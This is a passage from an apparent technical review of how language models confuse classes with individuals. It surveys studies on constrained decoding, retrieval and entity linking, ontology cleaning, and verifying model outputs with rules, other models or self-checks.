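    "hospital_id": {"enum": ["H-014", "H-022", null]}
  },
  "required": ["facility_type", "hospital_id"],
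  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The correct record for the ambulance note has "regional hospital" in the first field and null in the second. The engine now blocks "a regional hospital", "string" and any invented name in the field for the individual. It can't block H-014 when the patient went to H-022 or when the note doesn't name a hospital. The separate field for the class should help because the model can record the type of hospital there, but there seems to be no published test of whether this reduces class-instance confusion.

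There is evidence that narrower constraints can improve answers in general. When Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of several names, limiting the answer to the right number of letters gave more consistent gains than enforcing JSON alone, up to 17.4 percent. This limit excludes only answers that cannot be correct. Restricting answers to a list of hospitals does the same, so it should help most when the model's errors are descriptions or invented names, and least when it confuses two real hospitals.

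### Field descriptions

A schema can also include a description of each field, such as "the identifier of one particular hospital, or null if the note gives only a kind of hospital". The engine doesn't enforce these descriptions, so they work only if the model follows them, as with any other instruction.

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, measured how much models use such descriptions. Ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories, whose names were invented so that the models couldn't guess what they meant. Lin put the same definitions either in the system prompt (the developer's general instructions) or in the schema's descriptions. GPT-4.1 scored 89.6 percent with the definitions in the system prompt and 77.1 percent with them in the descriptions, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 91.3 and 80.0 percent. For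 the other eight configurations, the difference was less than two points.

Lin then kept the correct definitions in the system prompt but gave each category in the schema another category's definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5 to 7.1 percent and GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 100 to 73.3 percent, while GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points. An outdated description in the schema can therefore lower scores sharply even when the prompt is correct.

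Adding a reasoning field before the category field had a larger effect than moving the definitions. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 77.1 to 97.9 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 81.7 to 99.2 percent even with its own reasoning mode switched on. A hospital record could similarly start with a field where the model copies the words that identify the hospital. If those words are "a regional hospital", null is the natural value for the next field. Lin tested only one small task, which did not involve classes and instances.

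### Building the classes first

Another approach takes the choice between class and instance away from the language model. *GrOIL* (Mridul, Talukder and Seneviratne, 2026) does this in a program that builds ontologies from life insurance contracts. The program first converts each contract into a graph of facts and the entities that take part in them. Each entity has a type, such as person, and can have roles, such as policy owner.

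The program builds the class level from the types and roles. If policy owners are consistently persons, it proposes PolicyOwner ⊆ Person. A language model names groups of similar terms and suggests missing broad classes, such as one for all exclusions. When the model places a class in the hierarchy, it must choose the broader class from a fixed list.

The program creates individuals only after it has finished the classes. It makes one for each entity, assigns it to existing classes by looking up its type and roles, and discards any link that doesn't match an existing property. The language model only has to find values such as dates and amounts in the text and attach them to properties from a fixed list, so it never has to choose between instance-of and subclass-of for a particular policy owner.

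This moves the risk to the first step. If the graph lists "a term life policy" as an entity, the program will make an individual out of a class. The rule for merging entities also requires them to have the same name and the same most specific class, so a woman who appears as the owner in one part of a contract and as a beneficiary in another could become two individuals.

Mridul and colleagues compared their ontologies with those from two earlier methods, one that prompts a single model directly and one that uses several model-based agents. The score was how well each ontology could answer a set of questions about a contract:

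| Contract | Single model | Several agents | GrOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivita | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Sentinel | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

Using the ontology to decide whether each of ten contracts covered 58 imagined events gave the right answer in 86.4 percent of cases, about the same as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the contracts directly (87.8 percent). A hand-built ontology got every case right, as the benchmark's design guarantees.

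All the contracts were synthetic, and the researchers did not count individuals recorded as classes or the reverse. They also did not test the program without its fixed lists, so the results do not show how much those lists contributed.

### Training on a validator's feedback

Constrained decoding leaves the model itself unchanged. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained models to follow schemas. For each task, the model writes several replies, and a validator scores each one by the share of its tokens that are correct. A reply with one misplaced comma therefore earns partial credit, which gives the model more to learn from than a simple pass or fail. Training then favours replies that score above the average of the others:

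A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other replies)

If three replies score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the first has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, and training makes replies like it more likely. The full method adds a similar term from a second model that also scores the replies.

The share of valid replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 36.5 to 79.7 percent on tests of complex schemas, special formats and difficult characters. With ordinary training on example replies, the share was 60.6 percent. The effect on other abilities was mixed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.9 to 90.9 percent, while accuracy on a harder mathematics test rose slightly.

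Like an engine, a validator does not distinguish a class from an instance when both are strings, so it gives "a regional hospital" full credit. It could even reward schema echo, since a schema like Rex's template validates against itself.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions harm reasoning. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1 percent in free text and 48.9 percent when the prompt required JSON with particular fields. When asked to join the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. However, JSON mode improved accuracy on some classification tasks.

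Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024, that the prompts for the two conditions were different. One prompt for JSON mode told the model to use a tool but didn't describe the tool or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better when software enforced the format: 78 percent versus 77 on GSM8K, 77 versus 73 on last letters, and 44 versus 41 on tracking shuffled objects. The company that published the reply, .txt, sells software for constrained decoding and so has an interest in this result, but later research supports the point about prompts.

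*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a very different result for the same Haiku model. On hard competition mathematics, its accuracy fell from 88.7 percent in free text to 52.5 percent in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89 percent. Fan's JSON prompt was long and asked for several fields, including a check of each step, and much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before it finished. An equally detailed prompt in prose, however, lowered its accuracy only to 80.7 percent.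 GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with enough tokens. Fan concludes that a format reduces accuracy little until the task is close to the limit of what the model can do. *The Constraint Tax* makes a similar argument about models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

In the most recent study, from October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues defend enforcement itself. Their proof uses the same Z as the formula for a single step. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer, that answer's probability under constrained decoding is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values at the steps that produce it. Each Z is at most 1, so the probability can't fall. In experiments with ten models, enforcing both the format and limits on the answer consistently matched or improved on the same prompt without enforcement. Reasoning inside JSON still often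 did worse than reasoning in free text, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the prompt.

The small drop in scores that Lee and colleagues found with enforcement may come from how they scored answers. They accepted a correct answer even if the JSON around it was broken, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. Geng and colleagues give an example of how this difference matters. If a model is about to write "89,000" in a number field, enforcement blocks the comma, and the model might continue with "890000". A person would have understood "89,000", but "890000" is wrong.

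The studies agree more on the remedy than on the cause. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and enforcing the schema only on the final record. In Fan's tests, the same approach recovered about 80 percent or more of the lost accuracy for Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Using a second request to format the answer nearly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that starts enforcing the schema partway through a single reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

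## Retrieving facts about the individual

A closed list of hospital identifiers stops a model from writing "a regional hospital" in a field for one hospital, but the information about where the ambulance went has to come from a record. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches documents or a database for text relevant to the user's request and adds it to the prompt. If a user asks whether Rex, a beagle, is afraid of thunder, and the search finds a vet's note about him, the model can answer from the note instead of guessing from what beagles are usually like.

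### From a mention to an answer

The system has to identify the words that refer to Rex, find candidate records, choose the right one and answer from it. At each step it can confuse Rex with his class or with another member of that class.

The words that refer to an individual may name only its class. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, give the example of a Japanese text about a "cruise ship", with a photograph showing the name Diamond Princess on the hull. A search for "cruise ship" alone would probably find an article about cruise ships in general, and the model might then describe a typical ship instead of this one. A model can also mistake the kind of thing a word refers to. Japanese newspapers abbreviate "the United States" to the single character 米, but one of the models took it for a surname and chose the article on the surname Mi.

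Finding candidates is difficult because many search systems compare vectors, and similar vectors often belong to different members of one class. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) split the risk disclosures of 5,210 companies into 508,714 passages and searched them for Moderna's supply-chain risks. The eight closest passages were all about supply-chain risk, but they came from five other companies, including NVIDIA and Open Text. The same question had worked on a single month of filings, which covered fewer companies. The passages were also too long for the search model to read in full, which may have contributed to the failure. Amin expects that filtering by each company's official identifier would fix the problem.

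A model may choose the wrong record even when the right one is among the candidates. For the Indonesian mention "Kinabalu", a search in Pengpun and colleagues' study ranked the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the correct answer, an electoral constituency, ninth, and the model chose the city. Agreement between models is only a partial safeguard. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models judged whether pairs of similar author names belonged to one person. They confidently agreed that seven pairs did, but one of those pairs was two different researchers, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who shared coauthors.

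A system doesn't always have to identify which individual the user means. *Time and Space* (2026) proposes working out an answer for each remaining candidate and replying if the answers agree. If a kennel has two beagles named Rex, the system can give Rex's breed without choosing between them, but not his weight. The paper's prototype checks at most two candidates.

Even when the individual's record has been retrieved, the model may state things that aren't in it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that had to summarize a patient's medical history from hospital records. The system reported Parkinson's disease, although the retrieved text didn't support this and the patient had been generally healthy.

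### Linking a mention to one entry

Entity linking means matching a mention to one database entry. Pengpun and colleagues tested it on news text in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese. Each example has a passage, an image and a marked mention, and the model must give the title of the matching English Wikipedia article.

They used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models in three sizes, each in a version trained to reason at length and a version without that training. The models worked with no search, with keyword search or with vector search. When search was available, the software forced one search and allowed up to 20. These are the results for the models with 8 billion parameters:

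| Correct titles | No search | Keyword search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 84.2% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Non-reasoning model | 83.5% | 78.6% | 82.9% |

Vector search raised the reasoning model's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. For the most obscure entities, the 5 percent with articles in the fewest languages, accuracy rose by 18.8 points, to 63.9 percent. Search probably helped less with common entities because the model already knew most of them.

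Keyword search was the weaker method. It found the right article on the first search 6 to 15 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 40 percent for vector search. It helped the reasoning model slightly but lowered the non-reasoning model's score by 4.9 points. The non-reasoning model searched about 3.6 times per example and wrote fewer than 31 tokens between searches, while the reasoning model searched about twice and wrote more than 1,400. Because it searched more, the non-reasoning model retrieved the right article more often, so its problem was in using the results. Keyword search raised the number of times the non-reasoning model confused the target with a related entity, as in the Kinabalu example, from 119 to 349.

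On the obscure entities, however, the same poor search improved the non-reasoning model's accuracy by 12.6 points. The model had few correct answers there for bad results to replace. Reasoning without search made no significant difference on those entities, which makes sense, since reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't have.

The pattern may not hold for every model. Search lowered the accuracy of both 2-billion-parameter versions. A reasoning model from another family, GLM-4.6V-Flash, improved on all 15 sets of rare entities but lost 2.7 points overall. Better search would probably help most, because no search had found the right article in 72 percent of the best system's 841 errors.

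### Several individuals with one name

Amin's study also tested what happens when people share a surname. Its hardest questions named a person and asked for every company where that person was an officer or director, along with each company's subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks. With one method, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote an ordinary database query, which usually matched on the name. With the other, it found the person's official identifier in a knowledge graph, and fixed code then fetched the matching companies' records.

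The ordinary queries merged different people in 6 of 15 attempts. When asked about Monica Lozano, for example, the model included companies that belonged to Mariano and Santiago Lozano. One of the five questions used a unique surname as a control, so a merger was possible in only 12 attempts and occurred in half of them. The identifier method merged nobody and passed 14 of 15 attempts.

A clearer description of the database made the merging worse. The model had often declined these questions before Amin added the description, but afterwards it answered them, sometimes about the wrong people. With vector search, the model made no false statements in 60 attempts, mostly because it declined to answer.

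These are small numbers from one model, and Amin both built the graph and wrote the questions. The mergers happened in database rows rather than passages of text. US company filings are an unusually favourable case for identifiers because every officer has an official number, while a folder of emails has no equivalent.

Without official numbers, a system can tell entities apart using descriptions it writes itself. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a knowledge graph of 1.6 million entities extracted from GPT-5.1. Each entity has an identifier and a short description, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film" for the film *Munich*. When a new fact mentioned Munich, the program retrieved up to five similar entries, and a smaller model determined whether any of them matched the mention. If none did,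 the program wrote a description for a new entry and checked it against existing entries with the same name.

Identifying entities by name alone would have merged 131,990 of them, about 8 percent, with at least one other. The researchers checked 100 cases where the program had matched a mention to an existing entry of the same name, and 98 were correct. They also checked 100 pairs of same-name entries, and all were rightly separate. The graph has 309 entries named "Faculty of Law", each at a different university. Merging them would come close to class-instance confusion, because the combined entry would describe a kind of faculty under what looks like the name of a single faculty.

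Keeping passages of text apart seems to be harder. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages about different things with the same name. They called an answer merged if it combined several answers without identifying whose they were. Llama 2 7B wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, combining Joseph Grundy's term with that of Felix Grundy, who served a century earlier. GPT-4 gave every answer and matched each to the right name on about 38 percent of questions, and on 58 percent after seeing two examples. The other answers fell short in various ways, including merging.

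Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, added false and irrelevant documents to questions of this kind. A correct reply about Michael Jordan's year of birth gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leaves out 1998, a planted false answer. The best standard method, using Llama 3.3 70B, got 32.6 percent of replies exactly right. That score doesn't distinguish replies that merged people from those that left someone out or repeated false information. The researchers got better results when they gave each document to a separate copy of the model and combined the replies afterwards. On AmbigDocs, this method scored 11.4 points higher than an earlier one that pools the documents.

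When an answer merges facts about different people, the error is hard to notice because each fact can be true of one of them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) makes this point about biographies that combine accurate claims about several people with the same name.

### An ontology in the prompt

Another approach is to give the model the class definitions. In the 2025 workshop paper *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues put the whole Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes, into the prompt. They wrote 60 questions and dropped nine as flawed. The other 51 fell into six categories: facts about named pizzas, subclasses, properties, classes that can't overlap, numerical limits, and combinations of conditions.

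The score is the cosine similarity, times 100, between the model's answer and a reference answer:

| Model | All questions, no ontology | All questions, with ontology | Named pizzas, no ontology | Named pizzas, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.7 | 34.7 | 47.6 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.5 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 54.2 | 49.9 | 74.2 |
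| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.7 | 60.3 | 54.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.4 | 55.2 | 58.7 | 82.7 |

The ontology raised the scores of every model except the smallest. Just telling the models to focus on pizza hardly helped. The file format mattered a good deal. Llama 3.3 70B scored 55.2 with the ontology in one standard format and 39.7 in another, which was lower than its score with no ontology.

These scores measure how closely an answer resembles the reference, so a wrong answer can still score well, and an ontology can raise the score just by supplying the reference's wording. The models' training data surely covered Margherita pizzas already, so some of the gain may come from showing the models that this ontology lists only mozzarella and tomato as toppings.

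The "named pizzas" category has only seven questions, and the researchers used classes such as MargheritaPizza for them because the Pizza Ontology contains no individual pizzas. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can look things up in a small ontology that fits in the prompt, but not whether an ontology helps a model distinguish this evening's Margherita from Margheritas in general. It also doesn't test for search errors, since the whole ontology is in the prompt and the model never has to search for the relevant part.

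### When the retrieved text supplies the wrong answer

Any retrieved passage can also mislead the model. A stray sentence about Honda was enough to change a model's answer about a film's language to Japanese, and vector search tends to return more misleading passages than that because it selects for similarity. When it retrieves the wrong passage, the passage is often about another member of the same class and contains the kind of value needed to answer the question.

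In *When Failures Propagate* (2026), researchers changed an answer in the retrieved text, and the wrong value reached the final answer in 53 of 346 cases (15 percent). *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that search agents did worse than the same models without search after researchers removed the evidence supporting an answer.

Whether retrieval is worth the risk depends mostly on what the model already knows about the individual. Retrieval adds little if the individual is famous, and a bad search can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Pengpun and colleagues' results suggest that even a poor search is better than none for an obscure individual. If the individual has an identifier, checking it before adding text to the prompt should reduce the risk in both cases.

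### What a direct test would compare

A direct test would need individuals who are exceptions to their class. If Rex is a typical beagle, a correct answer about him doesn't show whether the model used his record or his breed. Suppose instead that he has lost his sense of smell, and the question is whether he can follow a scent. Researchers could ask it with different text in the prompt:

| Text in the prompt | What the answers would show |
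|---|---|
| Only that Rex is a beagle | How often the model relies on the class |
| Rex's record | Whether retrieval corrects this |
| An article about beagles | Whether a page about the class makes it worse |
| Another beagle's record | Whether the model merges the two dogs |
| Rex's record without the fact about smell | Whether the model admits that it doesn't know |
| Unrelated text of the same length | Whether any extra text has an effect |

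The individuals should be invented, or at least newer than the training data. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that agents answered up to 44.5 percent of the questions in a popular search benchmark without searching.

None of these studies makes that comparison, though such a comparison may exist under another name. The nearest figure is Pengpun and colleagues' count of "concept granularity" errors, which fell from 61 to 45 when the larger reasoning model could use vector search. In their example, the answer "Islamic family law" for "Islamic tradition" replaces one concept with a neighbouring one, so the fall isn't evidence that retrieval reduces class-instance confusion.

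## Checking outputs after they are generated

Even when retrieval puts the right record into a prompt, the model can still write the wrong relation, so developers also check the output. Software can test it against fixed rules, a model can answer a second question about it, or a person can read it. A rule catches only the errors that break it, a model may repeat the mistake it is supposed to find, and people are slow and don't always agree.

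### What a rule can catch

Suppose an ontology states that nothing is both a person and an organization, and a model adds entries for the mathematician Ada Lovelace. A reasoner, which is software that works out what follows from an ontology's statements, would respond as follows:

| Entries | What the reasoner finds |
|---|---|
| Ada ∈ Person, Ada ∈ Organization | A contradiction |
| Ada ⊆ Person, Ada ⊆ Organization | A class that can't have any members |
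| Ada ⊆ Person | Nothing wrong |

If a rule says that two types share no members, an item assigned to both types breaks it. A class placed under both types doesn't break the rule, because the class could be empty, although ontology tools usually report such a class as a likely mistake. The entry Ada ⊆ Person, which treats Ada as a class, passes on its own, as would an entry listing Yale as a kind of university.

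To catch it, the ontology needs a rule about levels. In the terms that Patel-Schneider and Doğan use, person is a first-order class, so none of its instances can be a class. The rule works only if something else shows that Ada is an instance. A date of birth can do this:

1. Anything with a date of birth is an instance of person.
2. Ada has a date of birth, so Ada ∈ Person.
3. Person is first-order, so Ada can't be a class.
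4. The entry Ada ⊆ Person makes Ada a class, which contradicts step 3.

The Web Ontology Language lets a class and an individual share a name, but its usual reasoners treat the two as unrelated, so they would not detect that an output has treated a person as a class. A developer can instead query the database for every item that has both a date of birth and a subclass-of link, though this will miss people whose dates of birth aren't in the database.

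*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* reports the results of applying rules like the one about persons and organizations to a large database. In August 2024, Wikidata had statements that 7,027 pairs of classes could not share members. Wikidata's classes broke the rule for only 51 of these pairs, but this led to about 10 million violations. For example, "Turkmen tribes" came under both person and organization.

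Most of the violations followed from mistakes higher in the hierarchy. When the researchers kept only the most general class in each group of violations, 14,480 cases remained, and over 10,000 of those occurred because Wikidata used a single item, gene, for both a sequence of information and a physical molecule. The researchers concluded that there were at most 3,728 separate mistakes. These counts cover every kind of clash between classes, not only class-instance confusion.

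Software found the violations, but people had to work out the causes. Sometimes the rule was wrong. For example, a Wikidata rule allowed a vehicle to belong to no more than one of the classes land vehicle, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, which rules out seaplanes.

### Asking a model about class membership

A model can check entries that break no rule, because it can use the meaning of the words. In *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, Allen and Groth (2024) tested this on 20 classes from Wikidata and 19 from CaLiGraph, a knowledge graph automatically extracted from Wikipedia. For each class, they took 20 members and up to 20 non-members from a broader class. They gave seven models a description of each entity and a definition of the class, and asked them to write a rationale and then answer yes or no.

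They measured agreement between the model and the graph with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The best model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, agreed with Wikidata 83 percent of the time. About half the entities were in each group, so chance agreement is roughly 50 percent and κ = 0.33/0.50 = 0.66. On CaLiGraph, the same model reached a κ of 0.79. The lowest κ values were 0.24 for Llama 2 70B on Wikidata and 0.09 for Gemma 2B on CaLiGraph. All seven models are now old, so these scores are only a historical baseline.

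One of the researchers then looked for the cause of each of GPT-4's 213 disagreements with the graphs:

| Cause | Wikidata | CaLiGraph |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned incorrectly | 54 | 10 |
| The description lacked the information needed | 34 | 28 |
| The graph put the entity in a wrong class | 33 | 20 |
| The graph lacked a correct class link | 15 | 19 |

The graph was wrong in 87 cases, or 41 percent. Disagreements are therefore useful for flagging entries for human review, but they aren't reliable enough to justify automatic changes. The researchers didn't examine the cases where GPT-4 and the graph agreed, so they would have missed any mistake the two shared.

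The study measured whether models can detect a wrong class, which is a broader problem than class-instance confusion. If a graph records Yale as a subclass of university, a model asked whether Yale is a university will correctly say yes, and the wrong link will stay in the graph. Funk and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether an item is an instance or a subcategory, which tests for this error more directly.

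### Two attempts to clean Wikidata

In *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models*, Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024) used a language model to clean Wikidata's whole class hierarchy. They first decided which items were classes, using a rule that gave instance-of links priority over subclass-of links when an item had both. Hydrogen, for example, was an instance of chemical element and a subclass of energetic material, so they treated it as an instance. The rule made an exception for instances of metaclasses. Company remained a class because it is an instance of the metaclass type of organisation.

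The researchers identified metaclasses partly by looking for words such as "type", "style" or "category" in their names. This rule missed some metaclasses, including "economic concept". "Product" was an instance of "economic concept", so it stopped being a class until the researchers restored it by hand.

WiKC is a cleaned-up version of Wikidata's class hierarchy, with about 17,000 classes compared with Wikidata's 4.1 million. First, classes without names or instances were removed, along with everything under scholarly article, which left about 40,000 classes and 53,000 links. Mixtral 8x7B was then given the two classes in each link, with their descriptions, and asked whether the first was a subclass of the second, the reverse, equivalent or unrelated. A program used the answers to cut links and merge classes, then removed rare and uninformative classes.

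One of the links the program cut had made every city a mathematical object, by way of "spatial entity" and "geometric object". But Mixtral also made mistakes. For example, it correctly explained that an input device is a kind of physical interface, then gave the opposite answer.

To evaluate WiKC, the researchers sampled 100,000 entities and had Mixtral judge nearly a million statements about their classes in each hierarchy. Mixtral rated WiKC's statements more accurate than Wikidata's at every depth. However, Mixtral had also been used in the cleaning. If it misjudged one class as belonging under another, it could keep the bad link during cleaning and then approve the statements that followed from it.

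Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, replaced the single model with three from different developers: Mistral Small 24B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The program asks each model about every link in both directions, and the majority decides what happens to it:

| Is A a subclass of B? | Is B a subclass of A? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Keep the link |
| Yes | Yes | Merge the two classes |
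| No | Yes | Cut the link, or merge if cutting would strand a class |
| No | No | Cut the link, unless this would strand more than a few classes |

WiCleanData also enforces type constraints, which specify which classes of things can have a property. Wikidata's "notable work" constraint had flagged a correct entry about Max, an animal in the film *The Mask*. The new program broadened the constraint to cover any individual animal, so the entry passed. It then deleted the facts that still broke a constraint.

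The result has 35,000 classes. It keeps nearly all of the 50 million entities and 93 percent of the 450 million facts that the researchers started with. They had already excluded scholarly articles, entities without English names and links to outside databases. They also removed almost all of Wikidata's 38,000 metaclasses. Some items under those metaclasses were not classes. One example is Celahin D, which Peng and colleagues describe as a molecule.

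No fact in WiCleanData breaks a type constraint, but this is by design and is little evidence that the facts are correct. When each graph was used to classify entities it contained, accuracy was 55.1 percent with WiCleanData and 55.8 percent with Wikidata. When the score included missing entities, WiCleanData did better, at 40.8 percent against 34.4. One measure of how well the graphs grouped similar entities fell from 0.197 to 0.114, probably because of the missing metaclasses. Peng and colleagues did not compare the three models' answers with human-labelled links, so the error rate of the two-way questions is unknown.

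Neither project would properly repair Yale's entry. If Yale had only a subclass-of link and no instances, the 2024 program would count it as a class and then remove it for lacking them, while the 2026 program wouldn't count it as a class. Both would remove the false subclass, but neither adds the missing instance-of link, so Yale would still be absent from a list of universities.

### Rules before writing and review afterwards

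Two studies of software design compare class diagrams with and without a later check. A class diagram shows the classes in a planned program, their attributes and the relations between them. A diagram for a library might have the classes Book and Member and a relation showing that a member can borrow many books.

Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, had three models draw diagrams for 13 written descriptions, each with an expert solution. In one condition the prompt was minimal. In another it contained rules, such as quoting the text that justifies each class and not inventing details. In the last condition, the model also reviewed the finished diagram. The table gives the average F1 score, in percent, for classes, attributes and relations:

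| Model | Minimal prompt | Rules in the prompt | Rules and later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

The rules raised the average score by 4.0 percentage points. Adding the review lowered the score for two models and raised it for one, leaving the overall gain at 3.5 points.

This doesn't show that preventing errors is better than correcting them. The review looked for differences between the model's reasoning and its diagram, so it would miss a class that appeared in both but wasn't supported by the description. The rules in the prompt dealt with that kind of error. Rahmanian and colleagues point out that the rules and the review differed in both timing and target, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and target.

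Review worked better in a system that compared the diagram with the original description. *NOMAD* (Giannouris and Ananiadou, 2025) split the drawing of a diagram among several model-based agents and added a final one to correct the result. This raised the average F1 score from 0.836 to 0.885 with GPT-4o, and from 0.731 to 0.828 with DeepSeek V3. The comparison covers only one database of 21 classes. The researchers also generated its description from the correct diagram, which probably made the description unusually easy to check against.

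Both studies measured diagram errors in general and have no category for class-instance confusion. The nearest case is a NOMAD exercise about different types of robot. The expert solution made each type a subclass of robot, while NOMAD treated the types as possible values of an attribute. The scoring counted NOMAD's choice as an error, but the researchers accept that the description was ambiguous. As with Scrabble, the better choice depends on what the program needs to do with robot types.

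### Finding the step that failed

A failed check shows that something is wrong with the output, but not which part of the system to fix. *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow* (Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev, 2026) considers systems that use an existing ontology to turn text into statements about individuals. It separates the input, the generator that writes the statements, the required form of the output, the validator and the repairer, and argues that developers tend to blame the generator for faults that begin elsewhere.

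A statement must follow the grammar, use only terms from the ontology, and represent what the text means. Software can check the grammar and the terms fairly easily, but checking the meaning usually takes judgement.

Consider again the note that an ambulance took a patient to "a regional hospital". A model might produce one of these statements:

- `takenTo(Patient7, RegionalHospital)` puts a class where an individual belongs. Both the grammar and the terms may be acceptable, but a type check would reject it if `takenTo` requires an individual hospital.
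- `takenTo(Patient7, NorthgateGeneral)` passes the type check if Northgate General is in the ontology. Only a comparison with the note would show that the model had guessed.

Telling the model to try again won't help in either case, because the input doesn't name the hospital. The repairer should ask the user or leave the field empty. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the automatic checks first, then having a model review the meaning, and sending uncertain cases to a person. This advice is sensible but comes from experience with one system for the drilling industry, and the paper has no measurements of how well it works.

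### When the writer and the checker share an error

If a model writes that Yale is a kind of university because it doesn't distinguish instances from subclasses, it may approve the same statement when asked to check it. No study here measures how often this happens with classes and instances, but there is good evidence of shared errors in other tasks.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models, which answered questions about medical images and then judged answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even though they weren't told who the author was. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's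 own errors as for other models' errors. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90 percent of comparable ones of its own.

Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again often fails to reveal an error. When the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79 percent of cases. Repeated feedback also helped little. Over five rounds of checking and revising, the models corrected 1.5 to 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

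Part of the problem may be that models treat their own text differently from text by others. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when someone else presents them. This gap averaged 64.5 percent across models and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Moving the check to a new conversation should remove some of this effect, but Jin and colleagues still found a preference for a model's own errors when they did this.

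The task matters as well. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit of checking as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model is right 60 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the answers that a checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Across 37 models, gains were larger for logic and mathematics than for questions that depend on knowledge. A person who can't solve a sudoku can still easily check a completed one, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as producing it. Deciding whether Celahin D is one molecule or a kind of molecule is probably more like checking a fact.

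### Does a different model help?

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Using models from three developers, as WiCleanData does, is therefore a reasonable precaution.

The benefit has limits, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show with a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

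shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. They will both accept 4 percent if their errors are independent, and 8.8 percent if the correlation is 0.3. A more accurate checker reduces both parts of the formula in this example, while a more independent one reduces only the second.

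One study tested 15 open models using classifiers that read the models' internal vectors. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared error only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, shared error was slightly higher across families than within them. Another difficulty, reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong.

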